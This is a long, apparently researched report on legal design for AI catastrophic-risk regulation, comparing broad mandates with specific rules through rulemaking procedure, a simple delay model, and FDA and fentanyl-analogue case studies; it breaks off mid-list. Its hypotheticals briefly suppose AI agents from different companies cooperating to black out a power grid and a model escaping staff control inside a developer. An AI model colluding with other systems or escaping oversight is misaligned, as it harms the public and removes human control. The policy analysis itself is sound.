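# Can Broad Statutory Mandates Help AI Regulators Respond to Catastrophic Risks Faster Than Specific Rules?

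## Broad mandates, specific rules and how to measure a regulator's speed

Legislatures usually regulate dangerous products by passing a statute that an agency, such as the US Food and Drug Administration, carries out. Statutes differ in how much they leave to the agency. A broad mandate sets a goal or general standard, such as that a product be reasonably safe, and the agency works out what companies must do to meet it. A specific rule states in advance exactly what the law covers or requires, such as a list of banned substances or a maximum dose. Lawmakers who want to regulate AI have to choose between these designs or mix them, which is hard because nobody can yet write a full list of the ways AI might do harm. Recent US state laws address catastrophic risk from frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. Catastrophic risk here means roughly a foreseeable and material risk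 that one incident causes mass casualties or about a billion dollars of damage.

Both designs are hardest to apply to a catastrophic risk that no lawmaker foresaw. Suppose researchers find that AI agents from different companies, each harmless when tested alone, cooperate when they trade on the same electricity market, and that in a simulation they black out a region. In one imaginary country, a "danger statute" forbids developers to release a system that poses an unreasonable danger to the public, and lets an agency issue rules and orders to prevent such danger. In another, a "testing statute" requires developers to test every large model for its ability to help with biological weapons, hack computers and evade human control, and lets an agency fine developers that don't run the tests.

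On the day of the discovery, neither country has a binding measure against the danger. Under the testing statute, every company has already complied, because the listed tests examine one model at a time. The agency has no breach to pursue until the legislature amends the list. Under the danger statute, the agency can begin work the next morning, but it must still decide what "unreasonable" means here, put that into a form that binds companies, and defend it against a developer who argues that a blackout in a simulation proves little.

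### Three choices behind the word "vague"

The danger statute and the testing statute differ in how exactly they describe the duty on companies, how much power they give the agency to change that duty without going back to the legislature, and whether they require the agency to act or merely allow it to. Calling the danger statute vague and the testing statute precise, as critics would, conflates these three separate choices.

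A law can set a precise number and still let a regulator change it. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, and the European Commission can amend that number as technology changes. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, compares this with two American designs. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump later revoked, used 10^26 operations as a placeholder and instructed the Department of Commerce to define the technical conditions and update them regularly. California's SB 1047, a bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have let a state agency reset its compute threshold from 2027. But the bill also required that a model cost more than $100 million to train, and only a new statute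 could have changed that figure. Because computing has historically become much cheaper over time, powerful models might eventually have cost less than that, and the agency could not have covered them by adjusting the compute threshold.

The three choices give eight combinations. The entries marked "invented" are hypothetical.

| Duty on companies | Can the agency change it? | Must the agency act? | Example |
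|---|---|---|---|
| Precise | No | Must | Invented: fixed tests, and the agency must block any model that fails one |
| Precise | No | May | Invented: the testing statute |
| Precise | Yes | Must | Executive Order 14110: a placeholder of 10^26 that the Commerce Department had to replace and keep current |
| Precise | Yes | May | EU AI Act: a threshold of 10^25 that the Commission can amend when necessary |
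| Broad | No | Must | Invented: a duty of reasonable care, and the agency must investigate every serious accident |
| Broad | No | May | Invented: a duty of reasonable care, and the attorney general may sue |
| Broad | Yes | Must | Invented: a ban on unreasonable danger, and the agency must issue testing rules within a year |
| Broad | Yes | May | Invented: the danger statute |

The EU entry is a borderline one, since "when necessary" sounds like a duty but leaves the timing largely to the Commission.

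Precision probably matters least of the three for speed. Who has the power to change the duty determines whether everyone has to wait for the legislature. Whether the statute says "must" or "may" determines whether an agency with the power to act will use it. Under the danger statute, officials could watch the electricity market for ten years without acting and break no law. Even a "must" is weak without a statutory deadline for the agency to finish.

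### How an agency makes a binding rule

A government can respond to the hazard with four kinds of instrument. A statute comes from the legislature. A regulation comes from an agency using power granted by a statute, and it binds the public as a statute does. For example, a federal energy statute covers "small electric motors", and in 2010 the Department of Energy issued a regulation that set the range at 0.25 to 3 horsepower. Guidance is an agency's published view of what the law means or how it plans to use its powers. An agency can issue guidance quickly, but guidance does not have the force of law (Congressional Research Service, 2025, *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking*), so a developer can lawfully ignore it. An enforcement action applies existing law to one company through an order, a fine or a lawsuit. It can be quicker than a regulation, but it reaches only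 that company, which may well dispute that the law covers its conduct.

If the danger statute were American federal law, a regulation would normally have to go through notice-and-comment rulemaking. The Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* describes this as the default unless the agency's own statute sets a different procedure. Suppose the agency wants developers to test their models in groups. Its staff need to gather a good deal of evidence before the public sees anything, because a court may later examine their reasoning. If the rule is economically significant, they also estimate its costs and benefits and send the draft to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs in the White House, whose review typically adds several months.

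The agency then publishes a notice of proposed rulemaking in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, with the substance of the rule and the legal authority for it. Anyone may comment. The agency has to consider the comments, respond to the significant ones, and publish a final rule with a statement of its basis and purpose. Companies ordinarily get at least 30 days before the rule takes effect, or 60 if it is a "major" rule, chiefly one with an annual economic effect of $100 million or more. Congress can reject a rule by joint resolution. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* puts the time from notice to final rule at several months to several years. Amending or repealing a rule takes the same steps as making one, so an agency that picks the wrong test has to repeat them to change it.

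Agencies can make rules faster in an emergency. An agency may skip notice and comment if it finds "good cause", meaning that the procedure would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". It usually issues an interim final rule, which binds companies on publication, and takes comments afterwards. For uncontroversial matters it can use a direct final rule, which takes effect on a set date unless someone objects. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits agencies for Congress. Its *Federal Rulemaking* (2026) examined 116 major interim final rules that agencies issued without a prior proposal between January 2013 and January 2025, and found that agencies cited good cause for 82 of them. During the pandemic agencies expedited 55 major rules on COVID-19. In other years they issued only two to ten major rules without a proposal. Congress can also authorise a faster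 process in the statute itself, as it did for the pandemic loan programme for small businesses.

Courts make the final decision on whether an agency has good cause, and they interpret the term narrowly. In cases collected by the Congressional Research Service, courts allowed the Federal Aviation Administration to respond to seven fatal accidents in nine months by imposing helicopter safety rules at once. They also allowed the health secretary to issue an emergency rule before an expected surge of COVID-19, and the Supreme Court did not fault the government for taking two months to prepare it. Courts have rejected claims of good cause when an agency relied on speculation or only on the general safety purpose of its statute, and when the agency had delayed acting, in several cases for six to eight months.

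An agency worried about the electricity market would have evidence from a simulation but not from accidents. The COVID-19 case suggests that a well-documented forecast can be enough, since the surge had not yet come. But the agency would need evidence of a specific harm that would happen if it followed the ordinary procedure, and it could not wait six months to act on the warning. It might also argue that advance notice would tempt developers to release models early. Courts accepted a similar argument for oil price controls in the 1970s, because sellers can change prices very fast, but rejected it for energy construction projects, which take a long time to plan. Releasing a finished model seems more like changing a price than starting a construction project, though no court in these cases had to consider a model release.

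An agency that relies too broadly on the exceptions to notice and comment may lose its rule in court. Hart-Curran and Kranz (2026), in *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration*, describe an interim final rule on immigration appeals that the Department of Justice issued in February 2026 under the exceptions for internal procedure and foreign affairs. A federal district court found that parts of the rule changed outcomes for people outside the government and vacated (cancelled) those parts. The government has appealed. Hart-Curran and Kranz also stress that many such rules take effect before any court can review them, so a rule that is eventually struck down may already have changed what companies do. This appeals to people who want a fast response to a real danger, but it is also the main objection for people who distrust the agency. Interim rules can also last a long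 time. According to an analysis that the Congressional Research Service cites, agencies never issued the promised final version for 69% of them under President Obama and 82% in the first Trump administration.

Courts can still strike down a rule that has gone through every step. They review whether the agency had the statutory power it claimed, and since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision of 2024 they have relied on their own reading of the statute to decide. (Separate doctrines limit how much power Congress can hand over.) Courts also review whether the rule is "arbitrary and capricious". *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) quotes the Supreme Court's *State Farm* test, under which a rule fails if, among other things, the agency "entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem". The agency may not yet know the important aspects of a hazard that is only months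 old.

### Rules, standards and the pacing problem

Legal scholars debated this choice long before AI, under the names "rules" and "standards". A posted speed limit is a rule, while a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed, which Montana tried from 1995 to 1998, is a standard. In the classic economic treatment, *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes the two by whether someone works out the law's content before people act, as with a rule, or afterwards, as with a standard. He treats the law's complexity as a separate question.

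Rules cost more to write and standards cost more to apply, because with a standard each adviser, official and judge has to work out again what the law requires. Which is cheaper therefore depends on how often the law is applied. In an invented example, a rule costs $10 million to write and $10,000 per use, while a standard costs $1 million to write and $100,000 per use. The rule saves $90,000 per use and recovers its extra $9 million after 100 uses, so the standard is cheaper only below that number. Kaplow adds that people can learn a rule's content more cheaply before they act, and so are more likely to comply with it.

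By Kaplow's comparison of costs, standards seem better suited to catastrophes because catastrophes are rare, but the comparison leaves out time. A standard that costs little to enact can take years to acquire definite content. If it acquires that content in a lawsuit after a blackout, that is too late for the people the blackout killed. An agency with a broad mandate usually fills it in by writing regulations, which are rules in Kaplow's sense. The mandate therefore moves the work of writing rules from the legislature to the agency, and from before the hazard appears to after it.

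The move might still help because technology changes faster than law, which scholars call the pacing problem. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson 2026) argues that agencies have this problem as well as legislatures. Layers of required analysis, White House review and anticipated lawsuits have slowed rulemaking so much, a condition known as ossification, that a rule may describe a technology that no longer exists by the time it takes effect. American export controls on supercomputers also fell behind the technology. In the 1990s officials defined a supercomputer by the number of theoretical operations it could perform per second. Ordinary computers kept reaching that number, so the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly. Eventually the measure itself became useless, which according to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* left the controls ineffective at best for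 several years. By then officials needed permission to replace the measure, not just to raise the number. The same could happen to compute thresholds for AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) criticises thresholds that rest on training compute alone and urges lawmakers to plan for updating.

Dickinson concludes, more radically, that most new technology should be left to general law, such as negligence and fraud, which courts can adapt case by case. Dickinson argues that legislators and regulators cannot foresee what a technology will do, and that early rules lock in their mistakes. This argument is strong for harms that courts can compensate but much weaker for catastrophic ones, because courts generally act only after someone is injured and sues. Dickinson's own examples also cast some doubt on how fast courts adapt. Congress drafted the Copyright Act of 1976 in technology-neutral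 terms, but video recorders and streaming still produced disputes that nobody had foreseen. Federal appeals courts disagreed for decades about what it means to exceed "authorized access" to a computer, until the Supreme Court decided the question 6–3 in 2021.

### Four dates and a simple model of delay

Arguments about how fast regulators act are imprecise without a defined start and end point. Four dates make it possible to compare the speed of regulators across drugs, banks, chemicals and AI.

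1. The first clear warning is the day on which someone with evidence alerted the public or the regulator. It is the softest of the four, because after any disaster somebody turns out to have worried earlier.
2. Legal power to act is the day on which the agency first had authority that reached the hazard. Under a broad mandate it may come decades before the warning.
3. The first binding measure is the first rule, order or statute that companies had to obey. Guidance and voluntary promises do not count.
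4. The outcome in court is the final ruling on that measure, if anyone challenged it.

The response time runs from the warning to the first binding measure. If the agency lacked the power to act when the warning came, the dates also show how much of the delay was due to the legislature and how much to the agency. For example, if a warning came in January 2027, the legislature granted the power in January 2029, and the agency issued its rule in July 2030, the response took 42 months. The legislature took 24 of those months and the agency took 18.

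This illustrative model, which is original to this report and uses invented numbers, compares the expected delay under a specific statute and a broad mandate. Let q be the chance that a specific statute already covers the new hazard, and L the time the legislature needs to pass a new statute. If the existing statute covers the hazard, there is no delay, so the expected delay is (1 − q)L. Under a broad mandate, the agency needs time A to act. A loss in court, which has probability p, adds a delay of R, so the expected delay is A + pR.

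If a hazard is very novel and the legislature is gridlocked, q might be 0.2 and L 36 months. The specific statute then gives an expected delay of 0.8 × 36, or 28.8 months. If the agency needs 12 months and has a 30% chance of losing 18 more, the broad mandate gives 12 + 0.3 × 18, or 17.4 months, which is faster by almost a year. The specific statute would be faster only if it had more than about a 52% chance of already covering the hazard, which is unlikely when nobody foresaw it. If lawmakers half foresaw the hazard, the legislature is alarmed and the agency is hesitant, the values might instead be q = 0.5, L = 12, A = 18, p = 0.4 and R = 24. The specific statute then gives 6 months and the broad mandate 27.6.

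A precise duty that the agency can amend has an even shorter expected delay in the gridlocked case. The agency has to act only when the existing text does not cover the hazard, so the expected delay is (1 − q)(A + pR), or about 13.9 months. This assumes that the agency's power to amend covers the new problem. The power to change a compute threshold, for example, would not help with AI agents that cooperate on an electricity market.

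The model makes optimistic assumptions about both designs. Enforcing a statute that covers the hazard also takes time, and an agency that is allowed but not required to act could make A very long. There is also a tradeoff between A and p, because an agency that hurries compiles a thinner record and is more likely to lose in court. When it loses, R is a gap in protection only if the court suspends or cancels the rule. The 36-month average for the gridlocked legislature could also represent an even chance of one year or five. In that case, the specific statute carries a 40% chance of a five-year gap, while the broad mandate's worst case, on the same invented numbers, is 30 months. For a catastrophic risk, the chance of a very long gap may matter more than the average wait.

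## The FDA: a poisonous medicine, thalidomide and COVID-19 tests

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has regulated medicines first under a narrow law and then under a broad one. The Food and Drugs Act of 1906 let federal officials pursue a few offences, chiefly adulteration and false labelling. In 1938 Congress replaced it with a law that required makers to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. Much later Congress added a flexible emergency power, which the FDA used for COVID-19 tests in 2020.

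### Elixir Sulfanilamide and the 1906 Act

Sulfanilamide, an early drug against bacterial infections, came as tablets and powder until 1937, when a salesman for the S. E. Massengill Company reported demand for a liquid. The company's chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a deadly poison. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) recounts that the company's laboratory checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not for toxicity. The 1906 Act did not require toxicity tests.

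Massengill began shipping the elixir in early September. On 11 October the American Medical Association received reports of deaths from doctors in Tulsa, and it soon identified the poison and warned the public. The FDA heard about the deaths on 14 October and put almost all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to work tracing bottles through salesmen, pharmacies and prescription slips. They and local officials recovered 234 gallons and one pint of the 240 gallons. The rest killed more than 100 people. Bren (2001), writing in the FDA's magazine, puts the number at 107, while The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* reports 71 adults and 34 children.

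Selling a poisonous medicine was not in itself an offence. The FDA made its 25 seizures on the ground that "elixir" implied a solution in alcohol, and this product contained none. If Massengill had called it a "solution", Ballentine writes, the agency would have had no authority to recover it. The company paid the maximum legal fine for misbranding, $26,100.

A specific statute had covered an unforeseen hazard by luck, and enforcement then took days. Congress was much slower: according to the FDA's history of the law, a bill to replace the 1906 Act had been stalled for five years before President Roosevelt signed it on 25 June 1938, eight and a half months after the reports from Tulsa. That is quick for legislation, but Congress already had a draft, and the elixir was not the first warning. The FDA's commissioner, Walter Campbell, pointed out that dinitrophenol, a weight-loss drug that had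 gone on sale some years earlier, was still causing deaths and blindness.

### Thalidomide and the 60-day clock

Under the 1938 Act, a company had to submit an application before selling a new drug, describing how it made the drug, what happened to animals that took it, and what doctors had observed in patients. The drug had to be safe for its proposed use, and Congress did not list the kinds of harm that counted. If the FDA did nothing for 60 days, the company could start selling. If a reviewer replied that the application was incomplete, the company had to resubmit it with more data, which started a new 60-day period.

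In September 1960, Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sleeping pill already popular in Europe. Supervisors at the FDA expected no trouble from a sleeping pill, so they gave the application to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined the agency a month earlier. According to Kelsey's account, which the FDA has published, she and the two colleagues who reviewed the chemistry and the animal studies all found gaps. Many of the clinical reports were testimonials rather than studies, and nobody had established how well the body absorbed the drug.

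Kelsey's first objections were therefore not about birth defects. Early in 1961 she read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* of 31 December 1960, from a doctor whose patients had developed a painful tingling in the arms and feet after long use of the drug. She asked Merrell for more evidence. Then she began to wonder about pregnancy, since a woman might take a sleeping pill for months and expose the fetus throughout. Merrell had only a study of use late in pregnancy. Kelsey recalled that she was concerned about the lack of evidence that the drug was safe, rather than about missing limbs in particular. In September 1961 Merrell brought its investigators together to argue its case, and they stopped criticizing the FDA when safety in pregnancy came up.

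The German paediatrician Widukind Lenz identified thalidomide as the cause of severe birth defects in November 1961. German authorities reacted quickly, taking the drug off the market ten days after he warned the manufacturer. But it had been on sale there without a prescription by 1957, and Bren reports an estimate of more than 10,000 children with deformities in 46 countries. Merrell told the FDA about the German withdrawal on 30 November and withdrew its application on 8 March 1962.

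Still, 17 children in the United States had deformities associated with thalidomide. The 1938 Act controlled sales much more tightly than testing. Merrell had sent more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,000 doctors as an "investigational" drug, and the doctors gave them to nearly 20,000 patients, several hundred of them pregnant. According to Kelsey, many of these doctors heard that the drug would soon be on the market and that they didn't need to worry much about records. The FDA had a list of only 30 or 40 investigators and did not learn of the others until after the withdrawal.

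The scandal revived a bill that Senator Estes Kefauver had introduced several years earlier, and President Kennedy signed the resulting amendments on 10 October 1962. Companies now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, obtain informed consent from patients in trials, and report adverse reactions. The amendments also tightened the FDA's control over human testing and ended automatic clearance, so a drug needed the agency's explicit approval. The testing rules closed the gap that Merrell had used, but the effectiveness requirement had little to do with thalidomide, which worked as a sedative.

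### COVID-19 tests in February 2020

Since 2004, the FDA has had an emergency power to authorise unapproved products for serious diseases once the health secretary declares that circumstances justify it. The agency must reasonably believe that the product may be effective and that its benefits outweigh its risks, and there must be no adequate approved alternative. The law does not specify which diseases qualify, and it requires less evidence than ordinary approval so that products can reach patients sooner.

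For some laboratories it had the opposite effect. Many hospital and university laboratories develop tests for their own use, and a different federal agency oversees them under a statute of 1988. Evans and Clayton (2020), in *Deadly Delay*, argue that Congress never clearly gave the FDA authority over these in-house tests. During the emergency the FDA nevertheless treated them as needing its authorisation. The main dates come from a review by the federal health department's internal watchdog, HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies* (2022):

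- **4 February:** The health secretary declares that circumstances justify emergency authorisations for tests. The FDA authorises the first one the same day, for a test from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which had completed its submission a day earlier.
- **10 February:** The CDC tells the FDA that ten public health laboratories have problems with one component of the test. Two days later the number is 26.
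- **21 February:** The FDA learns that only seven public health laboratories are using the test.
- **29 February:** The FDA lets qualified laboratories use their own tests before it reviews them, if they validate the test, notify the agency and apply within 15 business days. It also authorises a second test, from New York State.

For 25 days, the country had one authorised test, and most public health laboratories could not use it. Evans and Clayton describe a research laboratory in Seattle that prepared in January to look for the virus in swabs from a flu study, but had to stop on 16 February because it lacked FDA approval. They call the FDA's intervention "possibly the deadliest regulatory overreach in U.S. history".

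GAO's *FDA Took Steps to Help Make Tests Available* (2022) reports the FDA's defence that until the end of February no developer except the CDC had sent it clinical data to validate a test. Patient samples were scarce, and contamination at the CDC's factory had spoiled the first test, so testing would have started slowly under any law. But laboratories that thought they could not meet the FDA's requirements had little reason to apply. One developer told the inspectors that before 29 February the obstacles were too great for it to apply. Within a week of the FDA relaxing the requirements, seven laboratories notified it that they would begin testing, which suggests that the requirements had held back at least some of them.

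Of those seven, one later withdrew its test because of contamination and three had design or validation problems. The FDA found such problems in 82 of the 125 applications it analysed for laboratories' own diagnostic tests. It had been even more lenient with antibody tests, which detect past infection. From 16 March, developers could sell them without applying. By the end of April more than 150 were on the market, many poor or falsely advertised, and on 4 May the FDA began requiring commercial manufacturers to apply. The wider leniency lasted much longer, and GAO found that in September 2021 laboratories and companies could still offer 370 tests that the FDA had not reviewed.

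The dispute over legal authority lasted five years. In May 2024 the FDA issued a regulation that expressly treated laboratories' own tests as products it controlled. A federal court in Texas vacated the regulation on 31 March 2025. Manatt's *Court Strikes Down FDA’s Final Rule on Laboratory-Developed Tests* explains that the court assigned these tests exclusively to the agency that oversees the laboratories. The FDA did not appeal, according to AABB's *FDA Formally Vacates LDT Final Rule* (2025), and it restored the old text that September. The ruling did not concern the emergency policy of 2020, but it supports Evans and Clayton's reading of the law. The FDA had suffered a similar defeat in 2000, when the Supreme Court rejected its attempt to regulate tobacco.

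### The default and the burden of proof

| Episode | First clear warning | Legal power to act | First binding measure | Outcome in court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elixir Sulfanilamide | 11 October 1937 | Over labels, 1906; over safety, June 1938 | Seizures for misbranding, autumn 1937 | Fine of $26,100 |
| Thalidomide | 31 December 1960 for nerve damage; November 1961 for birth defects | 1938 | The ban on sale without a cleared application, in force since 1938 | None; the company withdrew |
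| COVID-19 tests | 10 February 2020, when laboratories reported the faulty test | 4 February 2020 | None; the FDA relaxed its own requirement on 29 February | No ruling on the 2020 policy; court vacated the later regulation in March 2025 |

The response time for thalidomide is negative, because the binding measure was in place before anyone gave a warning. In 1938 Congress made the standard general, but it also made "not yet" the default answer to a new drug and put the burden of proof on the company. The breadth of the standard may therefore not explain the early measure.

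If Congress had adopted the general standard but required the FDA to prove a drug unsafe before removing it, Kelsey's doubts in 1960 would not have kept thalidomide off the market, and the FDA would probably have acted only when Germany did. If Congress had instead kept the default but written a fixed list of safety tests with the elixir in mind, the list would surely have included a test for acute poisoning. Thalidomide might well have passed, because animals could take large doses without ill effect. The default gave Kelsey time to ask questions, and the general standard let her ask about a harm that nobody had listed.

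The default was weaker than "not yet" suggests, since an application was approved automatically if the FDA didn't respond within 60 days. Kelsey understood that this had once happened because somebody missed the date. According to Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?*, Kelsey would have had to show that the drug was unsafe to deny the application outright, and she had no such data. The Act did also allow the FDA to refuse an application if the tests were inadequate, but only after notice and a hearing. A letter calling the application incomplete avoided that dispute. Once the FDA had cleared a drug, the company had the advantage. Kelsey remembered the withdrawal of an approval as "quite a tedious procedure", which was a reason to settle every doubt beforehand.

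Withholding approval kept thalidomide out of pharmacies, but it also kept working COVID-19 tests from patients when waiting was itself the danger. The broad emergency power helped only after officials chose to relax it. A legislature that sets a default must therefore guess whether allowing a product too early or too late will do more harm. In the invented example of AI agents that black out an electricity grid, a ban on release without clearance would protect the public, but it would also delay a model that could find the grid's weakness first.

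### The drug lag

In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known estimate of the cost of the 1962 amendments. He counted new chemical entities, drugs with an active ingredient not previously on sale, and found roughly 40 a year in the decade before the amendments and about 16 a year afterwards. A statistical model based on the earlier years, which predicted new drugs from the size of the market, did not predict this fall. Peltzman also found little evidence that the amendments had spared consumers many useless drugs. He concluded that the net loss was like a tax of 5 to 10% on all American spending on medicines. At about the same time, the pharmacologist William Wardell showed that many new drugs reached patients years earlier in Britain than in the United States, and called the gap the "drug lag".

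Critics replied that the number of new drugs had started falling before 1962 and also fell in other countries. The economists Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas tested this in 1978 by comparing the United States with Britain. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. Regulation therefore seems to explain a good part of the American decline, but not all of it. Peltzman also counted a slight variant of an old pill the same as a major new treatment, so a 60% fall in his count need not mean a 60% fall in medical benefit.

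These estimates concern the 1962 amendments, but the law that stopped thalidomide was the 1938 Act. Companies introduced many new drugs under the 1938 Act, which suggests that requiring them to show safety hindered drug development much less than later requiring them to prove effectiveness. In the 1980s, under pressure from companies and patients, the FDA created faster routes to approval that often rely on indirect evidence such as laboratory measurements.

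The pandemic revived the argument over the FDA's caution. Rinehart's *Improving the FDA* cites an estimate that rapid home tests, if available from June 2020, would have prevented 117,000 deaths by the end of that year. The FDA's relaxed policy did not cover home tests, so its caution did matter here. But the estimate depends on manufacturers being able to supply the tests by June, and it would be wrong to attribute all of those deaths to the FDA.

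### Approval regulation for AI

Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, has examined whether the agency's methods would suit frontier models. In *An FDA for AI?*, he and Ezell define approval regulation as requiring a minimum set of experiments and a government licence that depends at least partly on their results. They expect a simple copy of the FDA's system to fit AI badly, partly because the product is hard to define, the harms are deeply uncertain, and risks may spread from one place to another. A pill has a fixed composition and dose, while a developer can retrain a model after release or connect it to new tools. Officials could track down most of the elixir, but nobody can recall a model once its developer has published its parameters and people have copied them.

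AI also has no agreed equivalent of the clinical trial, which is a serious objection, though the history of drugs weakens it a little. Kelsey was shocked by the quality of the trials that companies submitted in 1960, and she credited the 1962 amendments with part of the later improvement, so the legal requirement came first and helped to produce the method. Meanwhile, officials have to make decisions about AI without an agreed method. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objects that under the White House's executive order on frontier AI, officials have evaluated models and companies have withheld and re-released them, while nobody knows what made the models too dangerous or what would make them safe enough. Cato opposes pre-approval in general, but supporters of pre-approval also have to answer this objection, because a burden of proof is of little use if companies cannot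 find out what would count as proof.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, is more favourable. Its *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) traces the FDA's power to its control over market entry. A drug company that fails to satisfy the agency cannot sell its drug, whereas large technology firms can treat fines as a routine expense. The institute also advises Congress to delegate power explicitly, because courts now interpret ambiguous statutes for themselves. It gave the FDA's authority over laboratories' own tests as an example of such ambiguity, about seven months before the Texas court ruled against the agency.

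The opposing essay *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* extends the drug-lag argument. It argues that delaying a model could slow progress across the whole economy, and that large companies can survive the wait while start-ups and university laboratories cannot. The comparison with drugs is fair for ordinary benefits, but it leaves out how much more harm a wrongly approved model might do than a wrongly approved drug. Nobody has a good estimate of that. The two sides partly agree about the influence of large companies. The AI Now Institute cites an estimate that 65% of the FDA's work is funded by fees from the companies it regulates, and warns that this gives industry leverage.

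The thalidomide case is most relevant to when an AI regulator should check a system. Drug regulation begins with marketing, and the AI Now Institute asks whether a company that builds an AI system only for its own use is part of the market. A developer can run a new model inside the company for months before selling access to it. If the model can cause harm there, by helping staff with dangerous work or by escaping their control, a licence to sell comes too late, as it did for the patients who received Merrell's trial tablets. Congress addressed that gap in 1962 by regulating drug trials. For AI, a less demanding first step would be to make developers keep records of what they build and test, which AI Now Institute's *FDA for AI* (2024) describes as a large improvement on current practice even without a licence. Merrell's doctors kept few records of their trials, and the FDA could not reach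 all of their patients.

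## Fentanyl variants: banning drugs one by one or by class

Unlike the companies in the last section, which wanted the FDA's approval, makers of illegal drugs want nothing from a regulator, and some design their products to avoid legal bans. Fentanyl is a painkiller for severe pain, 50 to 100 times as strong as morphine. By slightly changing the molecule, a chemist can make a variant that may act much like fentanyl but isn't on any list of banned drugs. The US has tried four ways of dealing with such drugs: listing substances by name, adding substances to that list through an emergency process, banning anything "substantially similar" to a listed drug, and banning a whole chemical class.

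### Two routes onto the list

The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 sorts drugs into five lists, or schedules. Schedule I, the strictest, is for drugs such as heroin that have a high potential for abuse, no accepted medical use and no accepted safety under medical supervision. Fentanyl itself is in Schedule II because doctors use it.

Congress can add a drug to the list of controlled substances by statute, but the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), part of the Justice Department, usually does it. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Touby v. United States* (1991) describes the steps. The DEA asks the health department for a scientific and medical evaluation, and cannot list the drug if the department recommends against it. The DEA then weighs eight factors, including the drug's effects and how people abuse it, and goes through notice and comment. In the early 1980s, the process typically took 6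 to 12 months after officials identified a drug. Traffickers used that time to sell "designer drugs", which differed slightly from the listed ones.

In 1984 Congress therefore gave the government an emergency power. The DEA can put a drug in Schedule I temporarily if this is "necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to the public safety". It considers three factors instead of eight and must give 30 days' notice. It must notify the health department but does not need its approval. An order now lasts two years, and the DEA can extend it by a year.

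In theory, an order could follow a month after officials identified a drug, but GAO's *Synthetic Opioids* (2021) reports that, according to DEA officials, it typically took over a year. The notice period accounted for little of this. For cyclopropyl fentanyl, it lasted 44 days, from the notice in DEA's *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2017) on 21 November 2017 to the order in DEA's *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2018) on 4 January 2018. For a batch of seven variants, it lasted 50 days, from 13 December 2017 to 1 February 2018. Most of the year must have gone into the work before the notice. The DEA had to document harm, which was difficult when laboratories could not yet detect the drug or when few studies and death records existed.

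Between 2015 and early 2018, the DEA issued eight emergency orders that named 17 fentanyl variants. According to DEA (2018), manufacturers abroad responded each time by making another small change and smuggling in a drug that dealers could describe as uncontrolled. (An AI developer might similarly train a model just below a compute threshold.) Meanwhile, deaths involving synthetic opioids other than methadone, a group that includes fentanyl itself, doubled from 9,945 in the year ending January 2016 to 20,145 in the following year.

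### The ban on "substantially similar" drugs

These variants were already illegal, though dealers called them legal. Since 1986 the Analogue Act has treated an unlisted drug as a Schedule I drug if the seller intends it for human consumption and it resembles a drug in Schedule I or II. Its chemical structure must be "substantially similar", and so must its effect on the nervous system, or the effect that the seller claims or intends. The ban needs no agency action and covers a new variant from the day a chemist first makes it, so on paper its response time is negative, as in the thalidomide case.

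The delay comes in court, where a jury decides in each prosecution whether a variant is similar enough to a listed drug. No official can settle the question in advance, and the next jury may decide otherwise. Prosecutors told GAO that trials turn into a "battle of the experts", because both sides call chemists and nobody can ethically test the drug on people. In one example, which did not involve fentanyl, a substance was found to be an analogue in two cases but not in a third. Some prosecutors avoid the Act when they can by charging the defendant over a listed drug from the same seizure. These difficulties fit Kaplow's argument that standards cost more to apply than rules.

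Prosecutors must also prove what the defendant knew. Stephen McFadden supplied a video store in Charlottesville, Virginia, with "bath salts", powders that he compared to cocaine and often labelled "not for human consumption". A jury convicted him after the judge told it, in effect, that he did not have to know anything about the drugs' legal status or chemistry. In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court held that this instruction was wrong. The government must show that the defendant either knew the substance was controlled, even if he did not know which drug it was, or knew the features that make it an analogue, even if he did not know the law. The Court sent the case back to the appeals court to decide whether the error had affected the verdict.

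McFadden also argued that the Act might be unconstitutionally vague without a strict knowledge requirement. The Court answered that the statute was clear about what knowledge it required, and that requiring knowledge reduces concerns about vagueness anyway. The knowledge requirement therefore makes prosecutions harder but also helps protect the broad ban from constitutional challenge.

### Why the emergency power survived

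Daniel and Lyrissa Touby had a laboratory in their home for making "Euphoria", a stimulant that the DEA had listed by emergency order in 1987. They argued that Congress had unconstitutionally given away its power to legislate, since an official's order had turned their conduct into a crime. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. The Toubys conceded that "imminent hazard" gave the Attorney General an intelligible principle, the guidance that the Constitution requires, but claimed that criminal law needs something more specific. The Court did not decide whether it does, because this statute would pass either way. It pointed to these limits on the Attorney General, who had passed the power on to the DEA:

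- He must find that listing the drug is necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to public safety.
- He must consider the history and current pattern of abuse, its scope, duration and significance, and the risk to public health.
- He must publish 30 days' notice, notify the health secretary and take the secretary's comments into account.
- He must find that the drug meets the ordinary criteria for Schedule I.

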